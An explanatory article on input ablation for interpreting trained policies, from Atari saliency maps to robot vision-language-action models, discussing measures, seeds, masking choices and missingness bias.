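# Testing what a trained policy relies on by removing its inputs

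## What is measured when an input is taken away from a trained policy?

Input ablation tests what a trained decision-making system relies on. A researcher removes or overwrites part of the information the system receives, without changing the system itself, and records how its actions or its success change. Researchers use this method on programs that play video games, drive cars, control robots or carry out tasks with a language model.

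The terms policy, episode and return come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step, the system receives an observation, such as a camera image, a set of joint angles or a line of text, and responds with an action. The policy is the trained function that takes in the observation, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, and outputs either an action or a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game or one attempt to pick up a cup, and the return is the total reward collected in it. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1.

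Changing a policy's inputs can reveal what it relies on when watching it cannot. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) tested two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor, grass or sand, always indicated the pill's side, and agent B on every combination of floor and side. An observer would see no difference between them, since each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. Then the researchers set the pill's position independently of the floor. B still found the pill with probability 0.996, but A went left for a left-hand pill with probability only 0.536, and further tests showed that its choice followed the floor almost every time. Watching A longer in its original mazes could not have revealed this, because the floor there always matched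 the pill's side.

Déletang and colleagues altered the maze. Input ablation applies the same reasoning one stage later, to the observation on its way into the policy.

### The basic experiment and its yardsticks

The test runs the same policy on an observation o and on a copy o′ with one part removed, such as a patch of the image painted grey or a sensor reading set to zero, and compares the outputs. The result depends a good deal on what is compared and on what replaces the missing part, since a policy may react to a grey patch only because it never encountered one in training.

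Suppose a robot reaches a junction where a sign points left. With the sign in view, its policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1. With the sign masked, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

The crudest measure asks whether the preferred action flips. Here it does not, as "left" leads both times. Total variation compares the whole distributions, p before masking and q after:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| = ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3

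The sum runs over the available actions, and the result lies between 0 and 1. A result of 0.3 means that the two versions must choose differently on at least 30% of occasions, no matter how one pairs their random draws.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)] = 0.9 ln (0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 nats

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms. KL is not symmetric (swapping p and q in the same example gives 0.31), so a threshold on it means little unless the direction is stated. KL also has no upper limit. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses KL because total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, while KL has a simple formula for the bell-shaped ones common in robot control. Total variation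 never exceeds √(KL/2), which is 0.34 here.

One can also compare logits, the raw scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes saliency maps, the heat maps that show which parts of an image affect a policy's output, as differences in logits between an original and a modified image. In the robot's case, the gap between the logits for "left" and "right" shrinks from 2.20 to 0.41. But at a junction where the policy initially gave "left" a probability of 0.999, the same reduction would lower that probability only to 0.994. A large change in logits can therefore have little effect on what the policy does. When a policy outputs movements instead of probabilities, the natural measure is the distance between movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the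 mean squared difference between a robot's predicted actions under two instructions.

If the robot always takes its most probable action, masking the sign doesn't change what it does at this junction. If it draws its action at random according to the probabilities, masking the sign makes it turn right four times as often. Anyone who reports that an input "has no effect" therefore has to say which measure they used and how the policy picks its actions.

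Many policies come with a value estimate, which predicts the return still to come, and it is easy to check whether masking an input changes that estimate. However, a change in the estimate doesn't show that the policy uses the input to choose its actions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a car that navigates by road signs showing a direction and a distance. The car steers by the direction alone, but the distance helps predict the length of the journey, so hiding it can change the estimate without changing how the car drives. The same three researchers had argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that attributing a value estimate to its inputs explains a predictor, but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

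The other measure is the outcome, either return or the share of episodes that succeed. It can differ from the action measures without either being wrong. At the first junction in the example of Beechey and colleagues, left and right lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determines the turn but does not affect the distance travelled.

A single observation cannot show a pattern in a policy's behavior. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all queries. No individual choice of that song looks wrong, and only the pattern needs explaining. The paper proposes averaging some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations, which also works for ablation and needs no new episodes.

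### Keeping the dice the same

Many policies, and many of the simulators they run in, use random numbers, so two runs can differ even when no input has been removed. The standard precaution is to give both runs the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws.

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much the random seed alone can affect outcomes. They studied vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They reran episodes in which the robot had failed, keeping the starting position and instruction the same but changing the seed. Across three general-purpose models, 28.2% of 390 failures became successes. A researcher who had changed the instruction and let the seed vary could easily have credited the new wording with those successes.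 In their own tests of altered instructions, Park and colleagues kept the seed of the failed run and compared outcomes pair by pair on the same episodes.

Déletang and colleagues' simulator records the random seed as part of each run, so an analyst can rewind to any step, change one thing, and start a new branch from an identical past. The branches match exactly only up to the intervention. Once they diverge, the same random draws apply to different situations, so a fair estimate of the effect still requires many seeds.

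### One step or a whole episode

The junction example is a one-step test, which compares the policy's action on one observation with its action on an altered copy. In a closed-loop test, the input stays missing while the policy keeps acting and meets the consequences. As Zhang and colleagues define the set-up, the policy chooses its action from the altered observation, but the world's next state follows from its true state, so a sign masked in the robot's camera image is still on the wall.

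Small one-step effects can grow large in this way. Suppose the robot must pass ten junctions, each with a sign pointing left, and a single right turn ruins the journey. If it samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, it succeeds 35% of the time with the signs (0.9 to the tenth power) and 0.6% of the time without them. If the robot could turn back after a mistake, removing the signs might hardly change its success rate. A robot that always takes its most probable action would complete the ten junctions with or without the signs. Atrey and colleagues note that a policy's actions interact over long stretches of time, unlike in image classification, where a network only maps a picture to a label.

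Could one calculate the closed-loop damage from the one-step change and skip the episodes? Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Over all starting states, the worst loss of expected return is at most α times the largest total variation that any permitted alteration causes in any state, where

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max

and R_max is the size of the largest possible reward in one step. The theorem guarantees that a policy whose action probabilities barely move cannot lose much. As a forecast it is very loose. With a common setting of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max, whereas the gap between the best and worst returns imaginable is only 200 times R_max. The bound therefore becomes informative only when total variation stays below about 0.01 in every state. At 0.3, as with the masked sign, one has to run the episodes.

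### A response is not yet a use

The measurements described so far detect sensitivity, meaning that the output changes when the input does, for whatever reason. Reliance is a stronger condition, which holds when the policy uses the information in an input to choose its behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5, a widely used robot policy, on a simulated task of picking up a named object. It succeeded in 98.2% of episodes with the proper instruction and 64.9% with a random sentence in its place. By the basic removal test, the text matters. But when the instruction named a different object that was also visible and within reach, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% of trials and the newly named one in only 13.0%. Changing the wording could disturb the policy, but the wording seldom determined which object it picked up.

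Where possible, changing the information in an input is a better test than deleting it. The change is chosen so that a policy using that information would do some specific other thing, which the experimenter can then check for. A null result from deletion needs careful interpretation, since the policy may find the same information in another input.

### Masking, retraining and decoding

Masking an input at test time shows whether a particular trained policy responds to that input. The direct way to test whether the task itself requires the information is to train a new policy without the input. If the new policy performs as well as the original did with the input, the task can be done without it, even if the original policy performs badly when the input is masked.

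*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) formalized "remove and retrain" as a procedure for testing explanations of neural networks. Its advantage is that the new network is trained without the removed inputs, so their absence is not unfamiliar during testing. However, *GANMEX* (2020) notes that the result reflects the dataset more than any one trained model. Beechey and colleagues make a similar objection for policies, arguing that a policy trained on fewer inputs solves a different problem and need not act as the original would without those inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses a related choice in dividing credit among inputs and concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

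Beigi and Conneely ran both experiments in *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (September 2026), a study of violin bowing. They trained small networks to control the speed and force of a bow on a simulated string. The inputs were the position along the stroke, the previous commands, and four readings of the string's vibration. The score was the percentage of control steps in which the string kept up Helmholtz motion, the regular stick-and-slip cycle that sounds like a tone.

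Beigi and Conneely first froze the four string readings of a trained network at constant values and disturbed the bow in mid-stroke. The score rose by 16.8 points on the G string and fell by 41.1 on A and 55.9 on E. On D it changed by 0.8, well within the roughly four points that they treat as a tie between single episodes. They do not treat these numbers as a measure of what the readings contribute. The network was trained on varying inputs, so constant values produce combinations that were absent from its training, and freezing alone measures its reaction to unfamiliar input.

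For their main ablation, the experimenters therefore retrained from scratch without each group of inputs, on four strings and with four network designs. Removing the string readings lowered the score by an average of 12.4 points on A and 10.8 on E across the designs, but raised it on G for three of the four designs. The effects on those strings were in the same direction as in the freezing test but differed greatly in size, though the two tests also used different starting conditions. The direction could also change with the type of disturbance. When the experimenters reduced the friction between bow and string instead of disturbing the bow's speed, freezing the readings on G lowered the score by 13.5 points.

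Retraining did not cleanly measure what the task needs, either. The networks learned to imitate a rule that does not use the string's vibration, so training gave them no reason to use the readings as feedback. By Beigi and Conneely's own account, the comparison shows how the presence of an input changes what a network learns from the same training. Each retrained result also rests on one training run. Elsewhere in the study, networks of identical design on the same string varied across training seeds with standard deviations of between 4 and 24 points, so a five-point ablation effect from a single run is weak evidence.

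Decoding tests whether the network's internal activity contains the information. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether anything downstream uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the model's activations into many small components and deleted chosen groups. Deleting components that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped that answer, "True" or "False", on 13% of statements with 16 components and 27% with 54. Deleting a matched group selected as mattering only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting a random group flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the components, the contrast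 was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, so the components selected as mattering only to the probe also had some effect on the answer.

Jiang and colleagues found the same gap in their robots. Simple probes could identify the newly named object from the policies' activations with high accuracy, but the arm kept reaching for the old one.

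## How does blurring one region at a time show what an agent responds to?

An agent that plays a video game receives the whole screen at once, so researchers have to repeat the ablation in many places to find out which parts matter. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by blurring one small region at a time and recording how much the policy's output changed. Colouring each region of the frame by the size of that change gives a saliency map.

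The experiments used six games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Each network took in a frame as an 80 × 80 grid of grey values between 0 and 1, along with a memory of earlier frames, and produced action probabilities and a value estimate.

### From a blurred patch to a map

Let I be the current frame. The procedure starts by making A, a copy of the entire frame under a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Next comes a mask M, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that form a smooth bump around a chosen pixel (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame mixes the two images pixel by pixel:

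I′ = I(1 − M) + AM

The mixture is mostly the blurred copy near the centre of the bump, where M is close to 1, and mostly the original frame far from it, where M is close to 0. If the bump has height 1, the mixture is 61% blurred at five pixels from the centre and 14% at ten, so the patch has no visible border. Greydanus and colleagues describe the effect on the ball in Pong as added uncertainty about where the ball is. The blur nearly deletes an object this small, since a lone bright pixel on a black background keeps only about 2% of its brightness.

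The network then runs on I′, with its memory of earlier frames left as it was, and the policy's score for that location is

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u is the list of logits, one for each action. The formula adds up the squared changes in all the logits and halves the total. The score for the value estimate V has the same form:

S_V(i, j) = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

Scoring every pixel this way would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the frame.

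They chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper, but a bright spot on a logit map can mark a region that has no influence on the choice of action. Suppose that masking the sign at the junction lowers the robot's logit for "left" by 1.79 and leaves "right" unchanged. The score is ½ × 1.79², or about 1.6. Now suppose that masking another patch raises both logits by 1. The score is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1, but the probabilities don't change because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

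### Why a blur?

Earlier studies of image classifiers covered each region with a grey square, which is simpler than blurring it. Greydanus and colleagues object that a square adds colour and edges that were not in the picture. They give the example of a classifier that becomes more confident that an image contains an elephant when a grey square is added.

The usual tool for studying game-playing agents at the time was the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Gradients take little compute, but the maps they produced for these agents were hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the kind of change a gradient represents, which can point in any direction, including towards images that no game would ever display. A blur instead represents a change people can understand, a loss of detail in one place.

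Blurring changes only what varies from pixel to pixel, so it has no effect in the middle of a flat patch of colour, and the score there is zero even if the policy depends on that colour. The maze agent described earlier relied on the floor instead of the reward pill. If that floor were a uniform green or yellow, a blur map could highlight at most its edges.

Dark areas of the maps also need careful interpretation. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a fully predictable game by executing a fixed series of moves. They may be right, but the blur affected only the latest frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's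 path from its memory of earlier frames. They perturbed the memory itself in a separate experiment. Atrey and colleagues recommend treating such maps as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses, which still need testing.

### A planted cue

Normally nobody knows what a trained network relies on, so there is no known answer to check a saliency map against. Greydanus and colleagues created one by planting a cue. They wrote a strong "expert" agent's most probable action into a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from these frames. An agent could succeed by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game.

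Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell which agents had received real hints by watching them play. They could tell from the saliency maps in all three games tested, because the hint pixels stood out only for the agents that had received real hints.

This is good evidence that the method can find a cue that a policy relies on heavily. However, it is an easy case, because the hint was small, sharply drawn, fixed in place and enough on its own to predict the right action. The result also does not show that a policy relies on every bright region on a map.

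The researchers also tested whether the maps help people. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

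| Answer | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Every student saw the maps second, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same videos again. However, once they had the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information, which is hard to explain by repetition.

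### Naming the object, the property and the action

A blur map shows regions, not things, and because it squares the change, it does not show whether a region made an action look better or worse. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, offered a method with neither limitation, though they were responding to gradient maps and not to the blur. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures of each type. It then paints over one whole object in the background colour and computes

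w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and s_o is the same state without the object. The value of w is positive when the object raises the estimate, as a pellet might in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative when the object lowers it, as a ghost might.

Forty people were shown these object maps and asked whether each one matched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder task, they predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. The maps did help in particular situations. In one, 60% of the map group correctly predicted that the agent would continue down towards the dots, while 75% of the screenshot group expected it to turn left for a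 cherry.

Removing an object removes its position, size, type and allegiance all at once. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, separated these by editing one property at a time in a small strategy game they built. The agent received the game map as seven grey layers, each for one feature such as health, big forts or allegiance, so moving an object's pixels between layers could turn a friend into an enemy, a big object into a small one, or a city into a fort. Other edits deleted an enemy tank or changed an object's health by 30%. The agent had a separate estimate Q_c for each type of reward c, such as damage to enemy forts, and the score was the difference between Q_c(s, a) and Q_c(s′, a), where s′ is the edited state. Maps of these scores could show that an object's health mattered for one type of reward and its allegiance for another.

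Anderson and colleagues tested the maps on 124 people without AI training. Those who saw the maps described the agent's strategy somewhat better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). People who saw the maps together with bar charts of the predicted rewards did significantly better than people who saw neither. The method needs an input that is already divided into meaningful properties, which a camera image is not.

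The methods so far can highlight features that don't explain why an agent chose one action over the others. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White wins material with a bishop move. Removing the white queen changes the value of every move, so value-based maps highlight the queen, although it plays no part in the tactic. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy, so a map of policy changes highlights the pawn, although the value of the move played stays the same.

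Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities to filter out such effects. It begins by turning the Q-values into relative preferences and measuring how far the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing the queen lowers every Q-value equally, P does not change and Δp is zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the same kind of preferences among the remaining ones, and takes the KL divergence D between those preferences after and before the removal. A large D means that the removal reshuffled the other actions. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a term that shrinks as D grows:

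K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

To illustrate the formula, suppose the agent has three moves with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and it plays the first.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Object saliency w | SARFA score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.48 |

The knight supports only the chosen move and gets the highest SARFA score. SARFA excludes the queen, as intended, but not the pawn. Removing the pawn makes the third move the best one, which lowers the relative preference for the chosen move, and the term K reduces the pawn's score only from 0.59 to 0.48. Object saliency gives the pawn a score of zero because removing it doesn't change the Q-value of the chosen move.

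Puri and colleagues gave forty club-level chess players fifteen puzzles, some with maps highlighting the pieces behind the solution. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map, 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.6% with object saliency maps. Misleading maps evidently made the players do worse than they did with no map. But the experiment measures how well a map conveys the idea behind a move to a human player, and a map could convey that idea without accurately reflecting the program's own calculation.

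Like its predecessors, SARFA cannot show that an empty square mattered, because it works by removing pieces. Yet an open line is often the main reason for a chess move.

### Learning the whole mask at once

Blurring one patch at a time does not show whether the highlighted regions together are enough to produce the action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, argue that they often are not. The agent may act differently when everything else in the frame is blanked out.

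Their method, VisionMask, trains a second network to draw the masks. Given a frame s, it outputs one mask mᵢ for each available action i, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Each mask yields two pictures, one that keeps what the mask selects and one that keeps the remainder:

sᵢ = s·mᵢ + r·(1 − mᵢ)

s̃ᵢ = s·(1 − mᵢ) + r·mᵢ

The replacement value r is the game's background. The agent under study, whose weights stay fixed, then responds to all of these pictures. Write z_ij for its logit for action j when it sees the frame through mask i, and a for the action it really took. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the training loss is

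L_a = −log [exp z_aa / Σᵢ exp z_ai] − log [exp z_aa / Σᵢ exp z_ia]

Minimising the left-hand term makes the agent choose action a over its other actions when it sees the frame through the mask for a. Minimising the right-hand term makes the agent prefer action a more strongly under that mask than under the masks for other actions. A further loss pushes the agent to have no preference between actions when it sees only the rest of the frame. Another keeps the masks small, because a mask that selected the entire frame would otherwise be an easy solution.

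In the 2025 IJCAI version of their paper, Zuo and colleagues report how often the agent repeats its original action when it sees only what the map selects. In Super Mario Bros., the agent did so 95.9% of the time with VisionMask and 16.9% with either the blur method or SARFA. The figures were much closer in a highway-driving simulator, at 98.1% with VisionMask, 92.7% with the blur method and 97.6% with SARFA.

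This comparison favours VisionMask, because its training optimises almost exactly what the test measures. Another test deletes pixels in order of importance and tracks the average probability of the original action, so lower is better. On that test, VisionMask's lead over the blur method was large in Super Mario Bros. (20.4% against 56.4%) but small in the racing game Enduro (32.9% against 34.6%). Training against the agent's responses also risks teaching the second network to select pixels that trigger an action when shown alone but do not have that role in the full frame.

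### Following the maps through training

Most of these studies explain single decisions by a finished agent. Greydanus and colleagues also applied their method to copies of an agent saved during training. In Breakout, the maps from early copies were diffuse, while those from later copies concentrated on the ball and paddle. The researchers judged these changes by eye, on a few frames from games played by the finished agents.

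In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed blur maps for agents at successive stages of training on six Atari games. They compared these maps with a model of where expert human players look, trained on eye-tracking data. The correlation rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it, roughly in step with the agents' scores. The starting value matters for reading any such map because an untrained network has learned nothing about the game, so the initial agreement must come from the picture and the network's architecture.

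The maps also changed with γ, the discount factor for later rewards. In Breakout, maps for agents with γ = 0.9 centred on the ball, while those for agents with γ = 0.9999 centred on the display of remaining lives, which matters only much later in the game.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use blur maps and two gradient methods to cross-check their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the input pixels. For each map, they add up the scores of all the pixels belonging to an object, such as the ball, and average these totals over 50 observations. They use the same observations throughout training, so any change in an object's average must come from the network's weights.

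Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms in Breakout. Under all four, the ball and paddle came to account for a larger share of the agent's total response to blurring early in training, before scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a large store of past experience, and about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Shrinking the store of past experience lowered the bricks' share for DQN and made those agents more robust.

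The blur maps also showed the preference for bricks, but they were noisier. In a custom version of Pong, more than 60% of the total importance in these maps fell on the background. Beylier and colleagues suspect that when a paddle passes close to the score display, some of its importance is also wrongly assigned to the display in imprecise maps. Absolute shares therefore depend on the method, and comparisons between agents are more trustworthy.

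Researchers have since applied the technique to continuous control, where the output is a movement. *ARB4WM* (2026) masks one image patch at a time and measures the change in the policy's average action, to see how maliciously altered images shift the regions that matter. It tests four agents on a simulated reaching task but uses only a single frame, so the result is an illustration and can't support a general finding.

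In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) study vision-language-action models by blurring many randomly chosen regions at once. A region's score is the average squared change in the robot's action over the random masks that blurred it. Even an irrelevant region gets a positive score, because other regions are blurred at the same time, so only differences between scores are informative. The researchers then compute what share of the highest-scoring regions lies on things that should not matter, such as walls, reflections and distractor objects. They report that this share predicts how well a robot policy copes with unfamiliar conditions. To compute it, someone must first decide which parts of the scene are irrelevant to the task.

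## What should replace the removed input?

A trained network takes a fixed number of values, so removing an input usually means replacing it with something else. An 80 × 80 game frame with a patch "removed" still contains 6,400 grey values, and the policy processes the new ones as it does the rest. The altered frame may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any input from training. The replacement may also look like an object; a grey square on a road, for example, could look like a box.

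In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs and conclude that none is free of assumptions. This is partly because many of them have to define what an input's absence means.

### What each choice assumes

Suppose a car has two obstacle gauges. Each reads 1 when something blocks the road and 0 otherwise, so they always agree. The road is blocked half the time. The car's policy doesn't use the second gauge and brakes with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × (first gauge). Right now the road is blocked, so the car brakes with probability 0.9. A researcher then removes the first gauge in four ways.

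| Replacement for the first gauge | Readings the policy receives | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 1 | 0.1 |
| Average reading | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Reading shuffled in from another moment | 0 or 1, and 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Reading consistent with the second gauge | 1 and 1 | 0.9 |

The policy is the same in every row, but the measured effect ranges from 0.8 to nothing.

Zero can be a meaningful reading, although it is a popular replacement because it seems to stand for nothing. Here it means a clear road, and for a robot's joint angle it might mean a straight arm. If the road had already been clear, replacing the reading with zero would have changed nothing, even though the policy would have relied on the gauge just as much.

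Replacing an input with its average avoids extreme values, but the average may be a value that never occurs. For example, if the input is 1 when there is an obstacle and 0 when there isn't, its average could be 0.5. The formula above handles 0.5 smoothly, but a neural network trained only on zeros and ones may respond unpredictably. Similarly, the pixel-by-pixel average of many camera images doesn't look like any picture a camera would take.

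A shuffled reading comes from a real observation, so it is realistic by itself, but it may not be realistic in combination with the other inputs. Two gauges that always agreed in training can now disagree. Drawing a reading that fits the remaining inputs avoids this problem, but then the test measures what the first gauge adds to the second rather than whether the policy uses the first. In the example it adds nothing, so a careless researcher would conclude that the policy ignores the only gauge it uses. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of sampling agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. Sampling consistent values also requires a model of which values go together, and that model can be wrong. Calculating Shapley values involves the same choice.

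Researchers can also blur an image, which tests reliance on detail, as described earlier. Noise removes detail too, but adds its own texture. Painting over an object in the colour of its surroundings can give the most natural picture, but it replaces one piece of information with another. If a researcher paints the ball out of a frame of Pong, the agent receives a frame with no ball, as happens between points, rather than one in which the ball's position is uncertain. It may then act as it would between points.

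### Crossword puzzles and missing patches

Much of the evidence on the damage done by replacement values comes from image classifiers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a network responds to the covering instead of to what is still visible. They compared two networks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset. The first, a ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture and needs a value for every pixel, so they painted the removed patches black. The second, a vision transformer, splits the picture into patches and processes each one as a separate token, so they could drop tokens without replacing them.

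When the researchers blacked out a random half of each picture, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the new predictions were largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer's predictions stayed the same for much longer, and when they changed, the new ones tended to be related to the originals.

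The bias also affected explanations. LIME, a widely used explanation method, scores each region of an image by covering many combinations of regions and fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the top regions under any two colours agreed little more than random selections would. The researchers then covered the highest-scoring regions and counted how often the ResNet's answer changed. The ResNet's own maps did no better on this test than maps made for the transformer or random maps.

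Retraining the networks with half the patches removed at random made the ResNet much more stable, and its own maps then beat the others. This method trains one network to cope with many different gaps, whereas the remove-and-retrain procedure described earlier needs a new network for each set of removed inputs. But unless the policy in use was trained this way from the start, the retrained policy being studied is a different one. The training also covers only certain kinds of gap. If a robot policy is trained with small random patches missing, its training still doesn't include scenes in which the robot's whole arm is invisible.

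Dropping tokens comes closest to real removal, and it is an option for the many recent robot policies that are transformers. But a network can depend on a token for reasons unrelated to its content. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in the robot policy π0.5 by stopping its movement-generating part from reading chosen tokens. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, blocking the tokens of the written instruction lowered success from 93.5% to 86.0%. Blocking two formatting tokens, a start marker and a line break that are the same for every task, lowered it to 57.5%. Neither change lowered success on three sets of shorter tasks. They also found that the start marker receives between 28% and 45% of the attention from various groups of tokens, so removing it may disrupt the network's internal workings without removing any information about the task.

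### Correcting the bias afterwards

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example. A classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but after irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, it classifies the scan as "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. They measure such shifts by counting how often the model predicts each class and taking the KL divergence of the class shares with masking from the shares without it. If a model labels 50% of complete scans and 90% of masked scans "healthy", and the rest "tumour", the bias is 0.37 nats.

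MCal leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. It replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets. It fits W and b so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the class the model chose for the complete input. This fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did when it used a separate correction for each proportion of missing input, but it usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all proportions. Models with built-in support for missing values can still be biased by them. XGBoost, a popular method for tables that accepts blanks, showed more bias on two of the three tables when missing values were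 left blank than when they were replaced with averages.

A low bias score doesn't prove that a replacement is neutral, and even the best possible classifier can have a high one. Suppose that 60% of scans are healthy and a researcher covers every scan completely. The best classifier would always answer "healthy", which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. MCal learns to restore the original answer, so it could understate the effect of removing something important. For policies, measuring the bias is perhaps more useful than correcting it. If covering random patches of sky makes a driving policy brake far more often, its responses to other masks made the same way are suspect.

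### Hiding a robot from its own cameras

Shi and colleagues also tested how the choice of fill affects complete robot tasks. They ran four vision-language-action models in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and covered either the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in the camera images while the robot worked.

The experiments used three fills for the masked region. Painting it in the colour of its surroundings removes its appearance and weakens its outline. Painting it black removes colour and texture but can leave a silhouette. A mosaic of coarse blocks hides fine detail but keeps the rough shape and position. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO-10 with the whole robot masked.

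| Policy | No mask | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 96.0 | 43.3 | 83.4 | 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | 75.0 | 3.4 | 30.2 | 39.2 |
| OpenVLA | 54.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

(π0.5 started from 75.0% here and from 93.5% in the token experiment, so its results in the two should not be compared directly.)

A researcher would conclude that X-VLA does not need to see the robot if they tested only the mosaic, and that hiding the robot makes X-VLA fail more than half the time if they tested only the background colour. The most likely explanation is that the policy can work from a rough outline of the arm, which the mosaic preserves and the background colour mostly removes. But the background colour also creates a scene that cannot have occurred in training, in which objects move about a table with no robot present. Some of the drop in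 success may come from the unfamiliar scene rather than from lost information.

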